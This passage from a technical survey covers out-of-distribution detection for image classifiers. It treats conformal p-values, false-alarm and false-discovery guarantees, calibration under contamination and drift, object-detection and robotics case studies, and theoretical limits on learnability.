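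In-distribution data can still help in choosing directions. Neither replacing the covariance with the identity matrix nor scaling features to length 1 uses out-of-distribution images, and the scaling helped most of the ImageNet models that Müller and Hein tested. Li and colleagues did not include the scaled Mahalanobis score among their "best methods", so they probably overstate the gap that existing detectors leave.

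Anthony and colleagues also found a correction that transferred. They identified five feature directions sensitive to the colour of calibration charts in skin photographs. Removing those directions narrowed the gap between colours for ink marks as well. Both artefacts vary in colour, so this transfer is much easier than one from unknown objects to textures.

### Why detection often works anyway

New objects usually lack some features of the known classes, and a detector can use that absence to flag a new object without having any feature for it. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed this as the main reason the largest logit works as a score. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, while images of the other four classes activated about 6.

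The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object will make a detector mistake it for a new one, because familiar features are missing. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in photographs of known classes, the AUROC against new classes fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. They expect the opposite error when a photograph shows a familiar object beside a new one, because the familiar object supplies all the usual features. The hypothesis also explains the failure in Li and colleagues' three-class experiment, since a dog has most of the features that distinguish a cat from a truck.

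Changing the training task should help if the task is the problem. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the same 10 plus 80 auxiliary classes, each with its own label. This encourages the second network to learn features that distinguish the auxiliary classes, whereas Outlier Exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on auxiliary data. When the score used only the logits of the original 10 classes, the AUROC for detecting the remaining 10 classes was 75.7% for the first network and 88.6% for the second. The gain might be smaller with less closely related auxiliary data. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into families of five, so most of the new classes would have had relatives among the auxiliary ones. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose only from 54.0% to 58.8%, so richer features alone did not make distance a good score.

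### Detecting the shifts that cause errors

A detector may still be useful if it detects the changes that matter in a particular application. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that detectors should be used to find subtle changes in appearance that reduce accuracy, rather than new classes. In a case study of software that outlines polyps in medical images, this approach cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. That figure depends on the costs assigned to errors and checks, so it would not apply directly to another clinic.

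*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) combines a detector's output with known error rates to estimate a network's accuracy over a period of use. On five benchmarks, the estimates were off by 0.02 to 0.1 on average. Estimating accuracy over a period is easier than judging each input, because a detector with known error rates can reveal a change in conditions even if it misses many images.

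Li and colleagues would usually prefer a network that copes with changes in appearance to a detector that flags them. They point out that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to such changes, which conflicts with using the same network's outputs to detect them. The conflict is weaker for changes that cause errors. If fog makes a network label a dog as a cat, the fog must have changed the features that determine the label, and a detector can use that change. Guérin and colleagues' proposal to detect wrong predictions directly depends on such changes. A detector can still fail if the foggy dog's features fall in the middle of the cat cluster, where both the distance to the cluster and the network's confidence look normal.

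## Guaranteed limits on false alarms

The false-alarm guarantee concerns only ID inputs, so it doesn't require a model of the features or assumptions about OOD inputs. It requires a calibration set and a way to convert the rank of a new score into a p-value, which measures how rare a score that high is among ID inputs.

### The conformal p-value

Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the OOD scores of the calibration inputs and $S$ the score of a new input. The conformal p-value is

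$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}.$$

The detector flags the input when $p \le \alpha$. Suppose 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score. Then $p = (1+19)/1000 = 0.02$, so the detector flags the input at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

The guarantee follows from ranks alone:

1. If the new input is ID and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, assuming no ties.
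2. If it has the $r$-th highest score, then $r-1$ calibration scores are higher, so $p = r/(n+1)$.
3. The detector therefore raises a false alarm when $r \le \alpha(n+1)$. The probability of this is $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$.

With 999 calibration scores and a 5% level, the detector flags an input if its score is among the top 50 of the 1,000 scores, including its own. This is equivalent to setting the threshold $\tau$ at the 50th highest calibration score. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they never add false alarms.

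The added 1 in the numerator matters most for small calibration sets. With 19 calibration inputs, one ID input in 20 outscores them all, but without the added 1 its p-value would be zero, which would imply that no ID input could score so high. With the correction, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so a detector with a 1% level would never flag anything. A 1% level needs at least 99 calibration points, and a 0.1% level needs at least 999.

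In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) call this way of calibrating a detector "conformal anomaly detection". Their software package can also calibrate an already trained model this way, given a held-out set of normal examples.

### One proof for all four families of scores

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for scores based on distance, energy, augmentation or learned variance. The only requirement is that the scoring rule treats calibration inputs and new inputs the same way. The simplest way to ensure this is to fix the rule before looking at either.

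The class means and covariance of a Mahalanobis score, the stored features of a nearest-neighbour score and the standardising constants of CORE must all come from data outside the calibration set. Energy scores, ensembles and variance heads need only the trained networks.

Augmentation scores and Monte Carlo dropout involve fresh random choices at test time. The limit on false alarms still holds if the detector makes these choices in the same way for calibration and new inputs, as iDECODe does.

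Conformal calibration also works without the Gaussian model used to set the chi-squared thresholds. A Mahalanobis score of 1,100 can't be compared directly with an energy of −7, but a p-value of 0.02 means the same thing for either score. The choice of score affects only the power to detect out-of-distribution inputs, so even an evidential network with an arbitrary split between its two kinds of uncertainty gets a valid false-alarm rate.

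### How far one calibration set can be off

The guarantee holds on average over both calibration sets and new inputs, but an engineer usually has one calibration set and keeps using it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) examines the false-alarm rate that engineer will get.

The answer again doesn't depend on the score. Replace each calibration score with the probability that a random ID input scores higher. If the scores have a continuous distribution, these probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With 999 points and a 5% level, the threshold is the 50th highest score, so the realised false-alarm rate is the 50th lowest of 999 uniform random numbers. In general, it follows the distribution

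$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

In the example, this distribution is Beta(50, 950), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half give a rate above 5%.

Novello and colleagues checked this law on real images. They split 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they used the remaining photographs to measure the actual false-alarm rate at a 10% level. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

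Stricter levels need more calibration data, because the standard deviation of the real false alarm rate, as a fraction of the level $\alpha$, is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ with $n$ calibration points. With 1,600 points, it is about 8% of the level when $\alpha$ is 10%, but 25% when $\alpha$ is 1%. Bates and colleagues point out that a detector set to a 1% level with 1,600 points could quite possibly have a real rate above 1.5%.

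### Calibration-conditional p-values

Bates and colleagues also construct p-values with a stronger guarantee. For a calibration set $D$ and an adjusted p-value $\tilde p$ of an ID input, it reads

$$\Pr_D\Big(\Pr(\tilde p \le t \mid D) \le t \ \text{ for all } t\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta = 10\%$, at least nine in ten engineers get a calibration set that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below whatever level they choose.

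The construction finds limits $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the $i$-th lowest of the same $n$ uniform random numbers is at most $b_i$ for every $i$ at once. It then replaces the ordinary p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. This works because the $i$-th lowest uniform number is the realised false-alarm rate of a detector that flags p-values up to $i/(n+1)$.

Many sequences of limits satisfy the condition. A standard inequality for distribution functions adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.04 for 1,000 calibration points and $\delta = 10\%$, so no adjusted p-value could be below about 0.04. Bates and colleagues prefer limits based on a generalised Simes inequality, which raise small p-values only slightly. For example, a p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.0046, and 0.025 becomes 0.038. The p-value of 0.02 in the earlier example would become about 0.031,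 so the detector would still flag that input at a 5% level.

The stronger guarantee reduces power. With 999 calibration points, the Simes version of a 5% test flags an input only if its ordinary p-value is at most 0.033. An engineer who will use only the 5% level can instead use the Beta distribution directly and flag ordinary p-values up to 0.041, with 90% confidence that the real false alarm rate is at most 5%. The Simes version is stricter because it covers all levels at once, which allows the engineer to choose the threshold after looking at the calibration scores. Bates and colleagues also use simulation to find limits that lose less power at moderate levels.

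### Conformal AUROC

The same uncertainty affects benchmark results, because a benchmark estimates the false-alarm rates on an ROC curve from a finite set of ID test images. Novello and colleagues replace the estimate at every threshold with the upper limit from Bates and colleagues' method. The area under the resulting curve is the conformal AUROC.

They recalculated OpenOOD results for a ResNet-18 with $\delta = 1\%$. On near-OOD data, the changes for four familiar scores were as follows (ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes):

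| Score | CIFAR-10, usual AUROC | CIFAR-10, conformal | ImageNet-200, usual AUROC | ImageNet-200, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 87.7% | 86.6% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Energy | 86.9% | 85.9% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.7% | 85.5% | 62.5% | 60.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.7% | 89.7% | 81.8% | 80.3% |

The correction needed to be 99% sure that the calculation does not understate false alarms worsens the results by roughly one to two points. But scores tested on the same images share some sampling error, so the correction overstates the uncertainty about which of two scores is better. It doesn't change the order of the four scores in the table on either dataset.

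The correction applies only to the false-alarm rate. Power is still estimated directly from the OOD test images, with no allowance for how few there are or whether future OOD inputs will resemble them. The corrections were larger and varied more on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets that are often much smaller.

### Many inputs at once

A low false-alarm rate doesn't ensure that most alarms are genuine. Suppose a detector with a 5% level and 60% power screens 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. On average, it correctly flags 60 OOD inputs and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. About 89% of its alarms are false, even though it meets the 5% limit on its false-alarm rate.

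The false discovery rate (FDR) addresses this problem. If a detector raises $R$ alarms and $V$ of them are false, then

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(1, R)}\right].$$

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as roughly the share of investigation effort that goes to waste. The usual way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For $m$ inputs, with $\alpha$ now the tolerated FDR, it has three steps:

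1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th lowest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$.
3. Flag the inputs with the $k$ lowest p-values.

With ten inputs and a tolerated FDR of 10%, the limits for the four lowest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If those p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.041, and the rest are above 0.1, the procedure flags three inputs, because the fourth p-value and all later ones exceed their limits. Flagging every input with a p-value below 0.05 would have flagged four.

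A rough calculation explains the limits. If the procedure flags $k$ inputs, its cut-off is $k\alpha/m$. If that cut-off were fixed in advance, at most $m \times k\alpha/m = k\alpha$ ID inputs would have p-values below it on average, which is a share $\alpha$ of the $k$ alarms. The real cut-off depends on the data, and a proof must account for this. The original proof assumes independent p-values.

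Conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually few high scores, the p-values of all new inputs tend to be too low. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is positive, meaning that a higher p-value for one ID input never makes high p-values for the other inputs less likely. An earlier theorem shows that Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid under such dependence, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$ times the share of test inputs that are ID. This assumes that the ID test inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration data.

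When many inputs are OOD, this bound is stricter than necessary. Storey's correction estimates the share of ID inputs from the number of large p-values, since OOD inputs rarely have them. If 4,000 of 10,000 p-values exceed 0.5, about 8,000 inputs are probably ID, and the procedure can use a proportionately higher level. Bates and colleagues proved that the correction preserves FDR control for conformal p-values, although it can fail for other positively dependent p-values.

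The size of the calibration set is critical when OOD inputs are rare. With 10,000 inputs and a tolerated FDR of 10%, the p-value cut-off for flagging $k$ inputs is $k/100{,}000$. With 999 calibration points, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure needs at least 100 inputs at that minimum before it can flag any. About ten ID inputs will reach it by chance. If there are 100 OOD inputs and 60 of them reach it too, the total is only 70, and the procedure will probably flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration points, the minimum is 0.0001, and ten inputs at that level are enough for the procedure to flag them.

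Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the method on a standard dataset of space-shuttle measurements. With a tolerated FDR of 20%, 1,000 calibration points were enough to reach 99% power, and 18% of the alarms were false. This was a single run on an easy detection task, so it illustrates the method but does not test its guarantee.

### Why Fisher's test fails

Sometimes the aim is to find out whether a batch contains any OOD inputs at all. Fisher's combination test adds up the evidence in the statistic

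$$-2\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_j$$

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. The comparison is valid for independent p-values. Applied to conformal ones, it can raise far too many false alarms.

Bates and colleagues show that the terms for any two ID inputs have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$. This is only about 0.001 for 999 calibration points, but a large batch contains a great many pairs. If each term has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the sum is

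$$m\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{m-1}{n+2}\right) \approx m\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

With three test inputs for every calibration input, the variance is about four times what the test assumes, so the standard deviation is about twice as large. The 5% cut-off should be 1.64 standard deviations above the mean but is only 0.82 standard deviations above it. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 20.5% rather than 5%.

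That figure is still an average over calibration sets. For the worst tenth of these sets, the chance of a false alarm is about 72% or more. Rescaling the statistic to allow for the larger variance brings the average back to 5%. Calibration-conditional p-values are another remedy, because the p-values of different inputs are independent given the calibration set, but they can greatly reduce this test's power.

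### Bounds on the actual share of false alarms

Controlling the FDR at 10% keeps the share of alarms that are false to at most 10% on average over repeated datasets. In any one dataset, this share, the false discovery proportion $V/R$, can be much higher. The guarantee also requires choosing the level in advance, so it no longer holds if an analyst gets too few alarms at 5% and then tries 10%.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, address both limitations. They compute an upper limit on the false discovery proportion for every cut-off $t$, and all the limits hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The analyst can therefore look at the limits for all cut-offs before choosing one.

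The method relies on the fact that the joint distribution of conformal p-values for ID inputs depends only on the sizes of the calibration and test sets. A computer can simulate it by ranking uniform random numbers, without any images or network. Song and colleagues repeat the simulation many times and find a curve $G(t)$ that, with the required probability, stays above the share of simulated p-values below $t$ at every cut-off. If the detector raises $R(t)$ alarms among $m$ inputs, then

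$$\frac{V(t)}{R(t)} \le \frac{m\,G(t)}{R(t)}.$$

For example, suppose $m$ is 10,000 and $G(0.001)$ is 0.002. If the detector raises 80 alarms at the 0.001 cut-off, at most 20 of them, or 25%, are false.

Two refinements tighten the limit. When the cut-off rises, the number of false alarms can't increase by more than the total number of alarms does, so a good limit at one cut-off also improves the limits at higher ones. The number of large p-values also gives an upper limit on how many inputs are ID, and this limit can replace $m$. Earlier limits allowed the same margin at every cut-off. Song and colleagues adapt the margin to the expected variation, which makes their limits tighter for very small p-values, where most detectors operate.

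### Using place, time and group

OOD inputs often occur in clusters. For instance, attacks on a computer network may be concentrated at certain hours. A detector could catch more attacks by requiring less evidence at those hours, but learning the hours from the test data can invalidate ordinary conformal p-values, which treat all inputs alike.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, solve this by pairing each test input with an extra ID example, its mirror. The method computes conformal p-values for both and divides them by the same weight, which is larger where OOD inputs seem common. If the test input is ID, it and its mirror are equally likely to have the lower weighted p-value. The number of mirrors with lower values than their test inputs therefore estimates the number of ID test inputs with lower values than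 their mirrors.

Suppose that below some cut-off, 80 test inputs beat their mirrors and 7 mirrors beat their test inputs. The method estimates the share of false alarms among the 80 as $(1+7)/80$, or 10%, and flags them if the tolerated FDR is at least 10%. The weights can come from the test data, as long as swapping a test input with its mirror doesn't change them.

The method needs only pairwise exchangeability, a weaker condition than exchangeability of all the final scores. However, it requires a mirror set as large as the test set, beyond the training and calibration data, so screening 10,000 inputs takes another 10,000 ID examples. Because of the added 1, the method can't flag fewer than ten inputs at a tolerated FDR of 10%.

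### Contaminated calibration data

All these results assume that the calibration set contains only ID inputs. In practice, it often contains a few unnoticed OOD inputs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power to detect OOD inputs.

Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration inputs are OOD and have the 20 highest scores. The threshold for a 5% level is still the 50th highest score overall, which is the 30th highest of the 979 ID scores. The false-alarm rate drops to 30/980, or 3.1%, and the detector misses more OOD inputs because the threshold is higher. If 50 of the calibration inputs were OOD and had the highest scores, the threshold would be above every ID calibration score.

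The rate rises only if the contaminating inputs have low scores. In the worst case, all 20 score below the threshold, which is then the 50th highest of the 979 ID scores. The rate becomes 50/980, or 5.1%, so this much contamination can push the rate only slightly above the guaranteed limit, even with a bad score. In Bashari and colleagues' experiments, contamination made the detector raise too few alarms on all nine datasets.

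Deleting the most suspicious calibration inputs to remove contamination can do more harm than the contamination itself. If someone removes the 20 highest scores from a clean calibration set, the new threshold is the 69th highest of the original scores, and the false-alarm rate is 6.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person inspect a limited number of the highest-scoring inputs, for example 50, and remove only those that are OOD. They prove that the resulting p-values are approximately valid under mild conditions, even if some OOD inputs remain.

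### Drift

Changing conditions are more dangerous, as when a street camera is calibrated by day and also used after dark. Suppose its calibration scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms. If darkness raises the scores of ordinary cars by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 26%. More daytime calibration data would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the daytime threshold, which is too low at night.

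A long run of low p-values suggests such a change, because p-values for ID inputs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe conformal martingales, which accumulate this evidence over time. A surge of genuine OOD inputs would also produce low p-values, so someone still has to find out which has happened. Hennhöfer and colleagues also point to newer conformal methods that relax the exchangeability assumption, some of which recover only approximate guarantees.

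### Unequal groups and reused images in object detection

Even with an exchangeable calibration set, a false-alarm rate that averages 5% can vary widely between groups of inputs. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the scores of known objects vary with the size of the box and with whether the image edge cuts it off. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) measured false-alarm rates for boxes grouped by these two properties. With one threshold for all boxes and a nominal level of 5%, the rates ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and from 0% to 36.6% on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes.

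PLUM applies a Mahalanobis score to length-1 features from inside the box. It then removes any remaining trend with size and ranks each box only among in-distribution boxes from the same group. The ranges narrowed to 0.8–7.5% and 2.6–5.8%. With grouping by size alone, one group on BDD100K still had a rate of 36.2%.

Ranking within groups also improved detection. For PLUM's distance score, the average AUROC rose from 74.2% to 93.0% on PASCAL-VOC and from 94.4% to 96.3% on BDD100K. This is possible because separate rankings change the order of scores between groups. A conformal p-value based on a single calibration set keeps that order, apart from creating ties, so it can't raise the AUROC. But each group needs its own calibration boxes, and a group with fewer than 19 could never trigger an alarm at a 5% level.

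PLUM takes those boxes from the images that trained the object detector. It uses separate images for the class means and for the ranking, but the network has already learned from both, which can cause extra false alarms. On validation images, the estimated excess was at most 5.2 percentage points in any group, compared with 21 to 49 points in the worst groups under a single threshold. The excess was statistically significant in 2 of 31 groups, and about 1.6 would be expected by chance. Reusing the training images seems to have added few false alarms here, but it could add more with a network that fits its training data more closely.

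Data can also be reused in a less obvious way, by trying several scores on the calibration set and keeping the one with the most convenient threshold. This treats the calibration inputs differently from new inputs, even if the network never trained on them. When data are scarce, Hennhöfer and colleagues suggest training several models, each on a different part of the data, and scoring every example with a model that didn't see it. This makes better use of the data, but the guarantees vary between versions of the method and differ from the exact guarantee for a separate calibration set.

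### Video frames and small samples in robotics

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one recording contain far less information than 999 separate scenes. At 30 frames per second, they cover only 33 seconds. If the lighting in that recording was good, all the calibration scores may be too low. PLUM treats boxes within one photograph as independent, which raises a similar problem because they share the same weather and camera.

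A safer approach is to calibrate on whole recordings. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) does this for robot arms that set tables and sort objects. The system tracks the objects and scores each moment by how far the scene departs from expert demonstrations. To set the threshold, it averages the scores of some normal runs at each moment. For each remaining calibration run, it records the largest deviation from this average. The threshold at each moment is that moment's average plus a quantile of these maxima.

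Each run counts as one sample, however many correlated frames it contains, so the level limits the share of normal runs that trigger any alarm. A 5% level per frame would be far less useful, because the table-setting demonstrations have about 670 frames each and a normal run would average about 34 falsely flagged frames.

Calibrating on runs leaves only a few tens of data points in this case, so small corrections matter. With 25 calibration runs and a 5% level, the correct conformal threshold is the largest of the 25 maxima. A new normal run exceeds it with probability 1/26, or 3.8%. The plain 95% quantile is the 24th of the 25, which a new run exceeds with probability 2/26, or 7.7%. Rolland and colleagues use the plain quantile and acknowledge that their nominal level is only indicative. Some test runs also last longer than the calibration runs. For the extra time, the system keeps the last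 threshold without any calibration data to support it.

The reported results don't show whether the guarantee held. At a nominal level of 5%, the system flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal moments, but the level limits the share of normal runs with a false alarm. A system that raised one false alarm in every 670-frame run would flag only 0.15% of frames but interrupt every run. The main calibrated comparison also averages over levels from 80% to 95%, at which most normal runs would trigger an alarm. The better of the paper's two scores performed best at levels between 5% and 15%, which are closer to what would be acceptable on a working robot.

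## Whether detection of unfamiliar inputs can be guaranteed

A calibration set of normal inputs can limit false alarms but not misses, however large it is. For every detector, there are OOD distributions that it flags no more often than it flags normal inputs. A guarantee on misses therefore has to restrict the OOD distributions it covers, and its value depends on how realistic that restriction is.

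### A distribution that the detector never flags

A detector with a fixed rule that flags 5% of ID inputs can miss an OOD distribution entirely. If we draw inputs from the training distribution and discard every one the detector flags, the remaining inputs follow a different distribution, because the discarded 5% can no longer occur. These inputs are OOD by the usual definition, but the detector accepts all of them. A detector that never flags an ID input has the same weakness. If its training data contains cats and dogs, a stream of only cats follows a different distribution, and the detector accepts every cat. Flagging 5% of inputs at random avoids complete failure, but it detects each OOD input with a probability of only 5%.

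Few people would want a detector to flag ordinary cats and dogs because the oddest ones had been removed, and OpenOOD's stricter definition does not count the remaining ones as OOD. The argument rules out a guarantee for every OOD distribution, but a guarantee might still be possible for distributions that differ clearly from the training data.

Total variation distance measures how clear the difference is. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs:

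$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{ID}}, Q) = \sup_A \big|Q(A) - P_{\text{ID}}(A)\big|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. Let $F$ be the set of inputs that a detector flags. Its power is $Q(F)$ and its false-alarm rate is $P_{\text{ID}}(F)$, which is at most $\alpha$. The two differ by at most the total variation distance, so

$$Q(F) \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{ID}}, Q).$$

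If a detector has a 5% level and the distance between the two distributions is 0.10, its power cannot exceed 15%, even if its designer knows both distributions exactly. Suppose 90% of the inputs from $Q$ are ordinary cats and dogs and 10% are aeroplanes, which gives a distance of 0.10. The best possible detector flags all the aeroplanes and 5% of the rest, so its power is 14.5%. Keeping both false alarms and misses to 5% requires a distance of at least 0.90.

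The bound can be loose. For the earlier pair of Gaussians with means 0 and 2, the distance is 0.68, so the bound allows a power of up to 73% at the 5% level, but the best detector reaches only 64%. A detector that uses only a network's features is further limited, because the feature distributions are never farther apart than the input distributions and may be much closer.

### What it means for detection to be learnable

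A weaker aim is to find a learning algorithm that works for a whole family of OOD distributions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, gave this aim a formal definition. A domain consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and the share $\rho$ of future inputs that are OOD. The risk of a detector $h$ in domain $D$ is

$$R_D(h) = (1-\rho)\,R_D^{\text{in}}(h) + \rho\,R_D^{\text{out}}(h),$$

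where $R^{\text{in}}$ measures errors on ID inputs, including wrong class labels, and $R^{\text{out}}$ measures misses. The algorithm receives $n$ labelled ID examples and no OOD examples, and chooses a detector $h_n$ from a set $\mathcal H$. Detection is learnable for a family of domains if some algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_D(h_n) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0,$$

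with the same sequence $\varepsilon(n)$ for every domain in the family. The definition compares the learned detector with the best one in $\mathcal H$. Learnability therefore does not guarantee a low miss rate if even the best detector is poor.

The paper's broadest impossibility theorem shows that detection is not learnable over the family of all domains, except in the trivial case where every detector in $\mathcal H$ flags exactly the same inputs.

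The proof uses the fact that any fixed detector's risk is a linear function of $\rho$. The training data contain no information about $\rho$, so the algorithm's expected risk is also linear in $\rho$. Now suppose the ID and OOD distributions overlap, with half of each spread evenly over the same region. The lowest possible risk is then $\rho/2$ or $(1-\rho)/2$, whichever is smaller. This minimum is zero when all inputs are ID or all are OOD, but 25% when $\rho$ is one half. A straight line that is near zero at both ends is also near zero in the middle, so the algorithm's expected risk cannot be close to the minimum at every value of $\rho$.

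This proof depends on $\rho$ being unknown. AUROC does not involve $\rho$, but Fang, Li and colleagues proved a similar impossibility result for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Suppose the ID inputs are ten equally common pictures, and the OOD inputs are either all copies of picture 1 or all copies of picture 2. Ranking picture 1 as the most suspicious gives an AUROC of 95% if the copies are of picture 1, but at most 85% if they are of picture 2. Ranking the two pictures as equally suspicious, above the rest, gives 90% in both cases. The algorithm cannot learn from ID data which picture will be copied, so however much data it has, its AUROC is at least five points below the achievable 95% in one of the two cases.

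Overlap is not the only obstacle. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Fang and colleagues also studied the family of all domains in which the ID and OOD supports are disjoint. They proved that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- For any given input, some detector in $\mathcal H$ flags it.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a detector in $\mathcal H$ can accept.
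- $\mathcal H$ has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way.

Ordinary classification is normally learnable when the VC dimension is finite, as it usually is for neural networks. With a large enough fully connected network, including one that uses softmax or energy scores, detection is learnable in this family if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

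Digital images meet that condition, but this has no practical use. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures. With finitely many inputs, a learner can memorise its training examples and flag everything else. Its false-alarm rate becomes low only after it has seen nearly all the pictures likely to occur.

Fang and colleagues present their results as theoretical support for softmax and energy detectors. The support is limited because the theorems show that some algorithm can find a good detector of this form, but not that ordinary classifier training does.

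The positive results cover narrower families of distributions. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, a single detector must come close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every OOD distribution in the family. The 2024 paper also states that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues becomes optimal with enough data if the inputs are bounded, a fixed gap separates ID from OOD inputs, and the ID classes themselves are learnable. It leaves near-OOD detection open.

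### Which assumptions are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of learnability. In uniform learning, one sample size is enough for every domain in the family. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm always stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs can vary without limit between domains. They leave out class labels and consider only cases where a perfect detector exists. Their results are as follows:

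| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Impossible | Impossible |
| A known minimum gap between the supports | Possible | Possible if the ID support has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Possible | Possible if the ID support has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex ID support | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
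| Disjoint supports, a convex ID support and an ID density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a bounded support |

**Disjoint supports.** In one case, ID inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. In another, the line has a hole, and every OOD input lands on a single point inside it. If the hole is small enough, the training examples will probably look the same in both cases.

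Suppose the learner accepts each point on the line with probability $c$. In a world where the OOD inputs land on one of these points, its risk is at least about $\rho c$. If there is no hole, it flags a share $1-c$ of ID inputs, which gives a risk of $(1-\rho)(1-c)$. The larger of these two values is lowest when $c = 1-\rho$, where both equal

$$\rho(1-\rho).$$

Letting $c$ vary from point to point does not help, because the hole could be anywhere. No learner can guarantee a lower expected risk, however much data it has. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of accepting every input.

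The same example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough if $\mathcal H$ always contains a detector that does well on both ID and OOD inputs. The example uses only detectors that accept every point on the line except one, and this class has a VC dimension of 1.

If every OOD input is at least a distance $g$ from every ID input, a detector that accepts only inputs closer than $g$ to a training example never misses an OOD input. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$ and a threshold of $g$. Its only errors are false alarms on ID inputs that are at least $g$ from every training example, and these become rarer as the training examples cover more of the ID support.

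If the ID support has a width of at most $R$ in $d$ dimensions, it fits into $M$ small cubes, where

$$M < \left(\frac{2\sqrt d\,R}{g}\right)^{d}.$$

One training example in a cube is enough to cover the whole cube. Garov and Chaudhuri show that

$$n = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{M}{\varepsilon}$$

examples keep the false-alarm rate to at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose the support is ten times as wide as the gap and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. In two dimensions, $M$ is at most 800 and about 155,000 examples are enough. In ten dimensions, the formula gives about $10^{21}$. This is a worst-case figure, and data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface would need far fewer. But for networks with hundreds of features, the formula gives no usable sample size.

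Without a maximum width, no single sample size is enough. For any sample size $n$, the inputs could lie on a chain of $3n$ small islands, each more than $g$ from the next, with $2n$ of them ID and $n$ OOD. The sample includes points from at most $n$ islands, and the learner cannot distinguish the remaining ID islands from the OOD ones. Its worst-case expected risk is therefore at least the smaller of $\rho$ and $(1-\rho)/2$. If no more than a third of inputs are OOD, this lower bound is $\rho$, the same risk as accepting everything.

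**A smooth density.** Picture the OOD density as the depth of a lake, with the ID inputs on the shore. If the lake bed has a limited slope, the water near the shore must be shallow, so few OOD inputs lie close to ID inputs. Formally, the density $f$ is Hölder continuous:

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$$

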